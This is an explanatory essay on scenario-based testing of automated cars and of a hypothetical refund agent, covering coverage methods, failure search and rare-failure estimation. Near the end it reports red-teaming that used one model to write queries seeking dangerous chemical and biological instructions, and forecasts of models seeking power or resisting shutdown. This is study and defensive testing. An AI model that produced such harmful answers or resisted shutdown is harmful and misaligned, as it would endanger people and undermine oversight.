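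The German research project PEGASUS gave testers of automated cars a checklist of factors. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists its six layers: road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes PEGASUS as a response to the problem that testing by distance driven was impractical. The project divided traffic into types of scenario with adjustable parameters, which teams could test in simulation, on proving grounds and on the road. ISO 34502 later made scenario-based safety evaluation an international standard, and Skoglund and colleagues name the standard as a source of more specific test methods.

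A list of conditions doesn't specify what the car must be able to do in them. Shinde and colleagues therefore combine the six layers with 21 behaviours, such as keeping a lane or responding to a car that cuts in. Each combination of a behaviour and a set of conditions defines a family of scenarios. They offer the 21 behaviours as an illustration, and another team could divide driving differently.

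The refund agent's tester can build a similar checklist from the customer, the order, the policy, the tools and the conversation, and ask whether each item could change the agent's behaviour. Numerical factors such as days since delivery need a few representative values. Wiesbrock and Großmann would keep splitting a range until they expect the same probability of failure throughout each part, and the 30-day limit is an obvious place to split.

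### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Testers of automated cars describe scenarios at three levels, called functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "On a motorway, a car from the next lane moves in just ahead of the automated car." A logical scenario lists the parameters and gives a range for each, and a concrete scenario sets each parameter to an exact value.

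| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60 to 130 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Gap as the other car crosses the lane marking | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 3 s |
| Road surface | dry or wet | wet |

Engineers and officials can agree on the sentence without technical detail, but a simulator can run only the concrete version. In that version, the automated car closes the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so it has about 3.6 seconds to react if neither car changes speed.

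The ranges also contain cases in which no driver could avoid a collision. If the automated car is travelling at 130 km/h and the other car moves in 10 metres ahead at 70 km/h, the automated car would have to brake at about 14 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres on a dry road allow roughly 8 to 10. If the requirement covers only preventable collisions, the tester has to separate the unavoidable ones from the rest before counting failures. Automated search can look for the worst preventable cases within the ranges.

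Mühlenstädt and Bause point out that the work that introduced the three levels gave no systematic way to decide how many concrete scenarios from a logical scenario are enough for meaningful coverage.

### Twelve tests for 216 combinations

The refund agent's tester settles on five factors.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English, German, Spanish, Polish |
| Order state | delivered 12 days ago, delivered 45 days ago, not yet delivered |
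| Policy case | ordinary, paid by gift card, over €200 |
| Tool condition | working, timing out, returning outdated data |
| Conversation length | one message, ten messages |

The five factors give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations, all of them possible. If the tester added "no such order" as an order state, it could not be combined with "paid by gift card", because there would be no payment. The tester should exclude such a pair before building the set, because deleting a test afterwards would also remove any other pairs that occur only in that test.

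A set of tests has two-way coverage if every value of each factor occurs with every value of each other factor. Two-way coverage needs at least 12 tests here, because language and order state have 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of values and each test can contain only one of them. Three-way coverage needs at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests.

Twelve tests are enough for two-way coverage. The tester gives each language three tests, one for each order state. In the English tests, the first order state goes with the first policy case and the first tool condition, the second with the second, and the third with the third. In the German tests, the policy case starts one place further down its list and the tool condition two places, each wrapping back to the top after the last value. In the Spanish tests, the policy case starts two places down and the tool condition one. The Polish tests can use any arrangement that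 includes each value once. The tester then assigns the two conversation lengths so that every other value occurs with both.

| Test | Language | Order state | Policy case | Tools | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | 12 days | ordinary | working | 1 |
| 2 | English | 45 days | gift card | timing out | 10 |
| 3 | English | not delivered | over €200 | outdated | 1 |
| 4 | German | 12 days | gift card | outdated | 10 |
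| 5 | German | 45 days | over €200 | working | 1 |
| 6 | German | not delivered | ordinary | timing out | 10 |
| 7 | Spanish | 12 days | over €200 | timing out | 1 |
| 8 | Spanish | 45 days | ordinary | outdated | 10 |
| 9 | Spanish | not delivered | gift card | working | 1 |
| 10 | Polish | 12 days | gift card | working | 10 |
| 11 | Polish | 45 days | over €200 | timing out | 10 |
| 12 | Polish | not delivered | ordinary | outdated | 1 |

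The tester verifies the set by counting pairs. Language forms 12 pairs with each of the three-valued factors, 36 in all, and each pair occurs exactly once. Any two of the three-valued factors form 9 pairs, which makes 27 across the three combinations. For example, gift cards are paired with a timeout in test 2, outdated data in test 4, and working tools in tests 9 and 10. Conversation length forms 26 pairs with the other factors, which brings the total to 89, and the set contains all of them.

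The set contains 117 of the 261 possible triples of values, or 45%. Only test 10 combines Polish with a gift card, and the tools work in that test, so an agent that fails only on Polish gift-card requests during a timeout would pass all twelve tests.

Even a covered pair may not test what the tester has in mind. Only test 5 combines "over €200" with working tools, and its order is 45 days old. The agent should decline the request because of the order's age, so the test never reaches the approval rule. A thirteenth test, with a recent order over €200 and working tools, fills the gap. The tester will find such gaps only by working out the acceptable outcome of every row.

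The record of omissions should list other languages, orders with several items, and customers who change their minds. It should also list gift-card orders over €200, which none of the 216 combinations includes because the table treats the two conditions as alternatives. If the tester makes payment method and amount separate factors with two values each, the number of combinations rises to 288, but the minimum for two-way coverage is still 12.

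### How many factors a software fault involves

Two-way coverage makes sense if most failures depend on one or two factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) looked for evidence of this in records of real faults by counting how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two.

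Researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large data-management system under development at NASA and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings would have found 97% of the flaws in 109 recalls of medical devices, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of a NASA spacecraft. It exposed over 80% of the faults that made the software produce wrong plans or fail to find a plan, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

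The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, and recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations where strong assurance matters. It adds that this coverage does not guarantee finding every defect.

The number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of factors in each combination. For a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests, but they estimate that covering all four-way combinations might take 20,000.

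The records probably make faults look simpler than they are. Of 342 recalls of devices with software, only 109 contained enough detail to count the conditions, and people are more likely to understand and report a failure that is easy to reproduce. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may be less suitable for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. This applies to the refund agent, because a customer's third message can change the meaning of the first, and the factor "ten messages" covers very little of that dependence.

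### Whether the rule carries over to learned models

The pattern may arise because all these studies concern software that people wrote. NIST's example of a two-factor fault is the condition "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". Programmers write conditions like this and seldom combine many variables in one, whereas a neural network's calculations mix all its inputs.

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) measured how strongly input variables, such as image patches, interact in trained networks. The networks relied on interactions among very few variables or among nearly all of them, and much less on interactions among about half. This gives a reason to doubt that complex interactions are rare in learned models, but it does not refute the interaction rule, because image patches are not test factors like weather or language.

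Early experiments with combinatorial coverage gave mixed results. Cody, Lanus and colleagues used it to choose test images that were hard for a classifier of handwritten digits (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2022). *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reported that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset.

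*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether tests of one or two changes can predict what happens under three or four. If changes such as blur and brightness act independently, their effects multiply. A classifier that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. A tester can check this assumption by comparing such products with measured results for pairs. Changes often interact, so *TestifAI* trains a second model on the results for single changes and pairs. Across four image tasks and one language task, this second model predicted overall accuracy under three and four changes with an error below 7% and saved 60% to 80% of the classifier runs.

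In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) looked at individual questions instead of averages. They gave each of four models 1,500 questions about pictures, and altered both the picture and the text. They used five kinds of change to the picture and five to the text, each at four strengths, so every question had 40 versions with a single change and 400 with one change to each. The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under all 40 single changes, but got 26% and 29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the answers to the combined versions of those questions were wrong. About 90% of the failures recurred when rerun, so randomness explains few of them.

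They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method exposed in the two Qwen models.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random | 43% to 44% |
| Two-way coverage | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% to 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | about 80% |

Two-way coverage did around ten percentage points better than chance but worse than a simple rule of thumb, partly because of how the researchers defined the factors. They treated the kind and the strength of each change as separate factors, four in all, so 25 tests were enough to cover every pair of values. But a failure may require one particular kind and strength of picture change together with one particular kind and strength of text change, which is a combination of all four factors. Had they defined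 only two factors, "picture version" and "text version", two-way coverage would have required all 400 tests. Readers therefore learn little from the term "two-way coverage" without the table of factors.

The two studies are compatible. A few simple tests can predict an average well and still miss many of the requests on which a model will fail, because rare failures hardly affect the average. Neither study tested agents that use tools, so the evidence for the refund agent is indirect.

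For the shop, the twelve tests are a cheap way to avoid forgetting a combination, but they do not justify calling the suite exhaustive. If there is money for more tests, the results from Wan and Wang support choosing combinations that earlier versions of the agent or other models failed. This is worthwhile mainly when records of those failures already exist, because collecting a comparable history from other models would have taken Wan and Wang more than 300,000 model calls.

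### Where scenarios come from

A factor table only outlines a scenario. Someone still has to supply the customer's message and the order it refers to, and the tester also needs ideas for factors missing from the table.

Usage logs are the best source for ordinary cases, because they contain real wording and show how often each situation occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that one can work out exposure from a continuous stream of data from cars on the road. Logs contain few rare events, though, and they cover only people who used the old service. The shop's logs, for example, omit customers who gave up before sending a message. If the logs come from chats with employees, customers may also write differently when they are chatting with a machine.

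Incident reports fill part of the gap because they concentrate on what went badly wrong. They omit unreported near misses and usually the many similar cases that went well, so a tester cannot calculate a failure rate from them. Reports about the old system may also miss the failures of a new one, such as an agent inventing a returns policy, which an employee is unlikely to do.

Experts can list situations that have not happened yet, such as a thief discovering a gift card loophole. They tend to leave out whatever seems too ordinary or too strange to mention, and their lists don't show how often each situation occurs.

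In automated driving, organisations also share scenarios through databases such as SafetyPool and StreetWise. Each typically covers one country or region and has its own format. The European project SUNRISE built a common interface so that a manufacturer can search several databases at once. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of coverage and a record of each search, so that someone else can reconstruct how the manufacturer chose its tests. A shared database cannot contain the details specific to one product, which are most of what matters for the shop's returns policy.

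Language models can write hundreds of scenarios in minutes, but someone has to check that the scenarios are valid. *AdaT2* (2026) generates tests for conversational agents on both sides of a boundary, such as a return on day 30 and another on day 31. It distinguishes boundaries stated in the agent's documents from those its language model has inferred from general knowledge. The refund agent might refuse worn shoes because many shops do, although this shop's policy does not mention them. A test can show whether the agent refuses them, but the tester cannot mark the refusal right or wrong until the managers decide on a rule. Customers written by a language model may also be clearer and more polite than real ones.

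### Measuring what a collection covers

A tester who collects scenarios from several sources needs to know what they cover together. A simple method is to compare the collection with a checklist. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist of 95 types of conflict from a large American study of everyday driving, such as a rear-end conflict or a turn across another car's path. People watch clips of about ten seconds and mark which types occur. Because this is expensive, *SCOUT* uses their labels to train a vision-language model, then trains a smaller model to reproduce the first model's labels from data that the car has already computed. Types that are rare on the road are also rare in the collection, so adding more ordinary driving fills the gaps slowly.

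Mühlenstädt and Bause observe that testers mostly measure coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three. A list of separate factors describes traffic poorly, since the number of cars varies and their positions relative to one another matter. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each scene as a network in which vehicles are points and relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction" are links. Software then searches the network for standard patterns and calculates the percentage of vehicles that fit them. Vehicles that fit no pattern show where the list of patterns is incomplete.

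A coverage percentage can mislead when it is based on only a few parameters. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports that 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction covered 100% of the parameter space, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods. The simulations vary the car's speed, the time to collision and the road's friction. If spread evenly, 1,880 runs allow about 12 values of each. That is thorough for those three parameters, but the 100% does not include other factors, such as a cyclist behind a parked van.

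The shop can get a more useful number by comparing its suite with its logs. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes set-difference coverage, the share of value combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If the logs contained all 261 triples from the refund agent's factor table, the twelve tests would lack 144 of them, or 55%. The tester can look up the missing triples and start with those that occur most often or could do the most harm.

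### Representative and stress suites

A suite that covers combinations evenly gives rare situations a far larger share of the tests than they have in real use. This helps the tester find failures, but the suite's score doesn't show how often customers will encounter them. A representative suite contains each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs in real use, while a stress suite deliberately includes more of the rare, difficult or dangerous cases.

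In the following invented example, the agent's pass rate depends only on the policy case, and chance plays no part in the results.

| Policy case | Exposure | Pass rate | Representative suite | Stress suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 98% | 882 of 900 | 98 of 100 |
| Over €200 | 8% | 80% | 64 of 80 | 80 of 100 |
| Gift card | 2% | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| All | 100% | 95.6% | 956 of 1,000 (95.6%) | 228 of 300 (76.0%) |

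The same agent scores 95.6% on one suite and 76.0% on the other. The first figure can be used to predict how many customers will get a bad result, about 44 in every 1,000. The second can't, because it would change if the tester added more gift-card cases. But the stress suite is far better for examining the agent's worst weakness, because it contains 100 gift-card conversations instead of 20.

Wiesbrock and Großmann show the difference on real models. They tested an object detector on images chosen to cover all two-way, three-way and four-way combinations of features, and the results did not match the quality its developers had reported. The stricter the coverage, the less the test images resembled the training data. Their second experiment used a model that recognises features of pedestrians and has a reported accuracy of about 0.955. An even spread over the combinations gave a clearly different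 figure. Weighting each feature by its frequency brought the result much closer to the reported accuracy, and it came closer still when they also modelled how features depend on one another, as height depends on age.

Such dependence matters for the shop too. If 2% of requests involve gift cards and 10% concern late returns, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.2% for requests that involve both. But people often buy gifts weeks before giving them, so the true share could be several times higher. If the logs are large enough, the tester should count combinations directly.

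A tester who knows the exposures can sometimes recover the real pass rate from an uneven suite by weighting each category's result by its exposure: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.956. This works only if the cases within each category are a fair sample of that category. If the tester collected the 100 gift-card conversations from complaints, or kept the ones that had broken an earlier version, 50% is not the real pass rate for gift-card conversations, and weighting the categories cannot correct it.

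A small group's failures can go unnoticed even when the overall rate is correct, as happened when the shop compared two versions of its agent. Wiesbrock and Großmann argue that where a feature such as skin colour should make no difference, the test cases should be spread evenly over its values, however common each value is. The shop can keep its representative suite for the overall rate and report a separate score for each language.

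## Finding edge cases that nobody listed

A factor table produces scenarios only from the values entered in it. The refund agent's table has no entry for a payment tool that reports an error after sending the money, so none of its 216 combinations tests what the agent does next. Testers call such situations edge cases, a term that covers rare values, boundaries and unusual combinations. An order for 400 jackets is a rare value. A return sent at ten to midnight on day 30 is at a boundary, where the required behaviour changes. An unusual combination joins values that are ordinary by themselves, as when a customer splits a payment between a gift card and a credit card, then returns one of the two items she bought.

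Testers must examine routine driving as well as unusual situations, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, because most driving is routine. If they made up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, a mile in them would be about 11 times as dangerous as any other.

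### Starting from the rules or from the harm

Boundary analysis starts from the limits in the rules. For each limit, the tester writes one case just below it, one at it and one just above it, such as refunds of €199.99, €200 and €200.01. The tester can find more boundaries by asking how the shop measures each quantity. Does day 30 end at midnight where the customer lives or where the shop is? Do two refunds of €150 on one order count as €300? The managers have to answer these questions before the tester can write the expected results.

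Ordinary code changes its behaviour exactly where the programmer set the limit, but a learned model may do so somewhere else. For instance, it may start refusing returns on day 28 because the customer wrote "about a month". So the tester should also try every day from 25 to 35, several times each.

In driving, physics sets some of the boundaries. A car that closes on another at speed v from a distance d must decelerate at a rate of at least v²/(2d) to avoid hitting it. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs a gap of at least 17.4 metres, before any allowance for reaction time. Gaps slightly longer than that are the most informative to test.

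Hazard analysis works backwards from the harm. ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for dangers that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises its steps using the example of automatic emergency braking. Analysts first name a hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, and the harm it can cause, such as a collision from behind. They then look for functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the specification or implementation, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, if a radar cannot distinguish a steel bridge from a stationary lorry, a low bridge just beyond the crest of a hill could be a triggering condition.

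The shop can do the same. The harm is a double payment, and the insufficiency is that the agent takes an error message as proof that the payment failed. The triggering condition is a payment tool that times out after making the payment, which is the scenario missing from the factor table.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the methods that Arab and colleagues combined in their T-junction study, has analysts consider four ways in which each of a system's actions could be unsafe. For example, the agent could fail to pay a refund that it owes, pay one that it doesn't owe, pay one before an employee has approved it, or stop halfway through an order with two items. Arab and colleagues also modelled how a hazard develops into a loss, so that their software could target scenarios at each stage. One stage, in which the car can no longer avoid the obstacle and tries to limit the damage,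 took up only 1.9% of the feasible parameter space, so tests chosen at random would seldom have reached it.

The standard doesn't treat such analysis as complete. It also requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing field testing and found none that could fully replace it.

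### How an automated search works

Software can search for failures that no analyst has thought of. The search needs a parameter space, a score, a rule for proposing the next test and a stopping rule. In the cut-in scenario, the parameter space is the set of ranges in the logical scenario, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres. The score measures how close a run came to failure. Here it could be the shortest distance between the two cars during the run, with zero meaning a collision.

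Suppose the automated car closes on the other at 40 km/h. Starting gaps of 40, 25 and 18 metres shrink to 21, 7 and 1 metres. The software next tries a gap of 16 metres, and the cars collide. A deceleration of only 3.9 metres per second squared would have avoided the collision, so the run counts as a failure. If the software had recorded only pass or fail, the first three runs would all have been passes, with no sign that smaller gaps were more dangerous. The search ends when it reaches its limit on runs or when, say, the last 200 runs have revealed nothing new.

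A good score is harder to define for the refund agent, because the database check returns only yes or no. The tester could score each scenario by the share of failures in ten runs, or by the amount overpaid. If the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of a wrong tool call is a finer measure.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a search for crashes can depend on the training data. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, to control the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car. The software received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. It made no progress, because almost everything it observed had nothing to do with crashes. The researchers then discarded the data from every moment without danger, 99.3%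 of all time steps, and the same algorithm learned to cause crashes.

Search methods differ mainly in how they propose the next test.

| Method | How it proposes the next test | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ignores earlier results | Cheap runs, failures that are not very rare | Needs 1,000 tests on average to hit a failure region that fills 0.1% of the space |
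| Evolutionary | Keeps the tests that came closest to failure, then alters and recombines them | Many parameters, cheap runs | Tends to gather around one failure |
| Bayesian | Fits a statistical model to the scores and tests where the model predicts failure or is unsure | Few parameters, expensive runs | The statistical model becomes unreliable as parameters multiply |
| Adaptive stress testing | Chooses disturbances step by step and favours likely ones | Events that unfold over time | Needs a realistic model of how likely each disturbance is |

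### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. This addresses a weakness of the other methods, since a search can almost always find some failure, but testers may learn little about the system from it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the automated car's lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no driver could avoid.

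*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which search software chooses disturbances at each time step, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian. The simulator applies them, lets the system under test react, and returns how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure occurred. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that if the simulation ends without a failure, the software loses points in proportion to how far it was from one. The software therefore learns first to cause failures and then to cause them with more likely disturbances.

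If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of a path is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the last-moment swerve has a probability of 1 in 100 million, while another crash needs three minor disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The second path has a probability of 1 in a million, which makes it 100 times as likely, so the search ranks it higher. It is also more useful to find, because better software might prevent it.

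Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, in simulated encounters of two and three aircraft. They reported the most likely near-collisions to the developers. In a second version of the method, they ran two simulators in parallel and searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. Before an update, the shop could similarly search for messages that the current agent handles correctly and the new one gets wrong.

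*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Knowing the most likely path to failure isn't enough to estimate the failure rate, because a million unlikely paths could together be far more dangerous than one likely path.

### Fuzzing the tools and writing scenarios with a second model

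Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs and watching what breaks. Testers of an agent can fuzz the harness with malformed tool calls, and they can also fuzz the replies that tools return to the agent. For example, a script takes a normal reply from the order database and changes one thing at a time. It deletes the delivery date, writes the price as "80,00", returns the same order twice, or delivers an error message after the payment has gone through. The rules that every output must obey, such as never refunding more than the price paid, serve as the oracle.

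Random changes rarely produce a believable customer, so testers use a second language model to write the messages. For the refund agent, the loop could work as follows:

1. The writing model receives the returns policy, a description of an order and a few earlier failures, and writes a new message with a matching order.
2. Ordinary code rejects impossible orders, such as one delivered before the customer placed it.
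3. The agent handles each remaining scenario several times, and the oracle judges the runs.
4. The writing model varies the scenarios that failed, for instance by changing the order of events or the customer's tone.

Such a loop can produce very many tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and sampled 100,000 of these queries from one prompt.

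One study examined whether a tester should pay for a better model to write the queries. It assumed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used a small trial to predict which model would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The prediction was right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the prediction was right 79% of the time. A small trial with both models is therefore useful mainly for avoiding a very bad choice.

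### Unrealistic and duplicate failures

Critics of automated search object that it produces failures that would never happen and many copies of the same failure. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020), for example, the search found that dense fog disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. Once a search finds such a shortcut, it tends to repeat it instead of finding other failures. The fog failure is valid only if the car's operational domain includes dense fog. Otherwise, the tester should check only whether the car detected that it had left its domain and stopped in a safe place.

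Jones and colleagues raise the same objection for language models, where an optimised prompt can produce behaviour too rare to come up in practice. They add that a search can miss real failures if it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck.

Testers can limit the search to plausible situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, did this in testing Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation. For cut-ins, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each case and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They dropped trivial cases and those that required harder braking than the recorded drivers had achieved, then sampled the difficult remaining cases more heavily. They developed the scenarios for the other skills in the same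 stages.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. The percentages that Liu and colleagues report imply 511 collisions in 2,349 runs. Four skills, including reacting to a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk, accounted for 454 of the collisions, so the total doesn't mean there were 511 separate faults.

The researchers then had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with aggressive traffic, which took some 936 hours on several 36-core cloud machines. They describe three of the problems they found:

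- After another vehicle edged into a roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers had not known about this bug, and they fixed it.
- When it had the right of way, Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. This led to several crashes, although the researchers call the behaviour understandable. Whether it is a failure depends on the requirement.
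- At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. The manual already listed this limitation.

Only the first of these was both new and beyond dispute. A report of a search should therefore give the number of failing runs, the share confirmed as valid, the number of distinct causes and the total cost. Suppose the shop spends €300 on 2,000 model-written scenarios, of which 60 fail. If a person confirms 40 of the failures and traces them to five causes, the shop has paid €60 per cause, plus that person's wages.

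Software can help with the grouping. Lee and colleagues mention an algorithm that sorts failures by their common patterns. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, presents a method that describes failures as logical rules about the disturbances over time, such as "the pedestrian stops and then starts again within two seconds". The surest check is to fix one suspected cause and rerun all the failures several times. The failures that disappear probably shared that cause.

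### Recovering the real rate from biased tests

Like a stress suite, a search produces failures far more often than real use would. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test its own weight, provided that the tests come from a known probability distribution. If P(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ f(x) · P(x)/q(x), summed over the n tests,

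where f(x) is 1 if the test failed and 0 if it didn't. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give this estimator alongside the plain one, which they call inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures.

Suppose foggy nights make up 1% of a car's exposure, and it fails in 20% of runs on foggy nights and in 0.01% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.21%. If the tester draws 1,000 cases as they occur in real use, only about ten fall on foggy nights. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

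√(0.0021 × 0.9979 / 1,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

or two thirds of the quantity being estimated. There is also a 12% chance that no run fails at all.

Now suppose the tester runs 500 cases on foggy nights and 500 in other conditions. Each foggy case has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and every other case a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The standard error falls to

√(0.01² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500 + 0.99² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 500) ≈ 0.05 percentage points.

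Plain sampling would need about 9,200 tests to match that.

In this example, most of the remaining error comes from the ordinary conditions, where failures are rare but carry a large weight. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 ordinary runs fails, which gives an estimate near 0.20%. A single failure would add almost 0.2 percentage points, roughly doubling the estimate. A tester who sees no ordinary failures and calculates the standard error from the results alone will get about 0.02 percentage points, which is far too small.

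### Accelerated driving tests

In a *Nature* study, Feng and colleagues used importance sampling for whole stretches of traffic. They started from a simulation in which the surrounding vehicles behaved like recorded drivers. They then trained a neural network to decide when one of these vehicles should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. All other vehicles drove normally. Because they knew the probability of each manoeuvre in both the original and the altered traffic, they could calculate the weight of every run. They rewarded the network for manoeuvres that made the final estimate more precise, so it didn't just learn to cause as many crashes as possible.

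On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million 400-metre runs in normal traffic and 3.21 of every 1,000 in the altered traffic. Weighting corrected for this difference by counting the average crash in altered traffic as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash, and the two methods' estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. These figures exclude the computing needed to train the network.

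The team also drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. The team calculated that with normal traffic, it would have taken more than 20 million runs on each.

The method requires that every situation that can occur and lead to a crash have some chance of appearing in the test. If the altered traffic never includes a motorcycle between lanes, no weighting can recover the crashes that such motorcycles would cause. In one variant of the training procedure that the team tried, the network produced more and more crashes, yet the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The study varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, not the weather. Its estimates match real driving only as closely as its simulated drivers do.

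Liu and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the method to laps of a whole town to test Autoware. With ordinary simulated drivers, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times higher. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other vehicles, so its rate excludes crashes caused by errors in its cameras and other sensors.

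### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Importance sampling requires knowing how likely each case is in real use, but nobody knows how likely a customer is to use a particular string of words. For language models, Jones and colleagues instead start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer (1 − p(x) in the notation used earlier). Measuring this probability for many queries shows how close the worst of them come to failure, even if no test has failed yet.

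The forecast extends the trend among the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that under fairly general conditions −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst 1 in 100 of the shop's messages have at least a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of making the agent pay the wrong account, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has been multiplied by 0.75. Multiplying it by 0.75 again gives a forecast of 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, for the worst 1 in 10,000, and once more gives 10^(−1.69), or 2%, for the worst 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

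They tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 other queries would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider comparison of worst-query forecasts, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical model was too low 72% of the time, and low forecasts give false reassurance. Forecasts were similarly useful for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although a model's answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

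With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%, so the shop could use it as a warning but not to show that it meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

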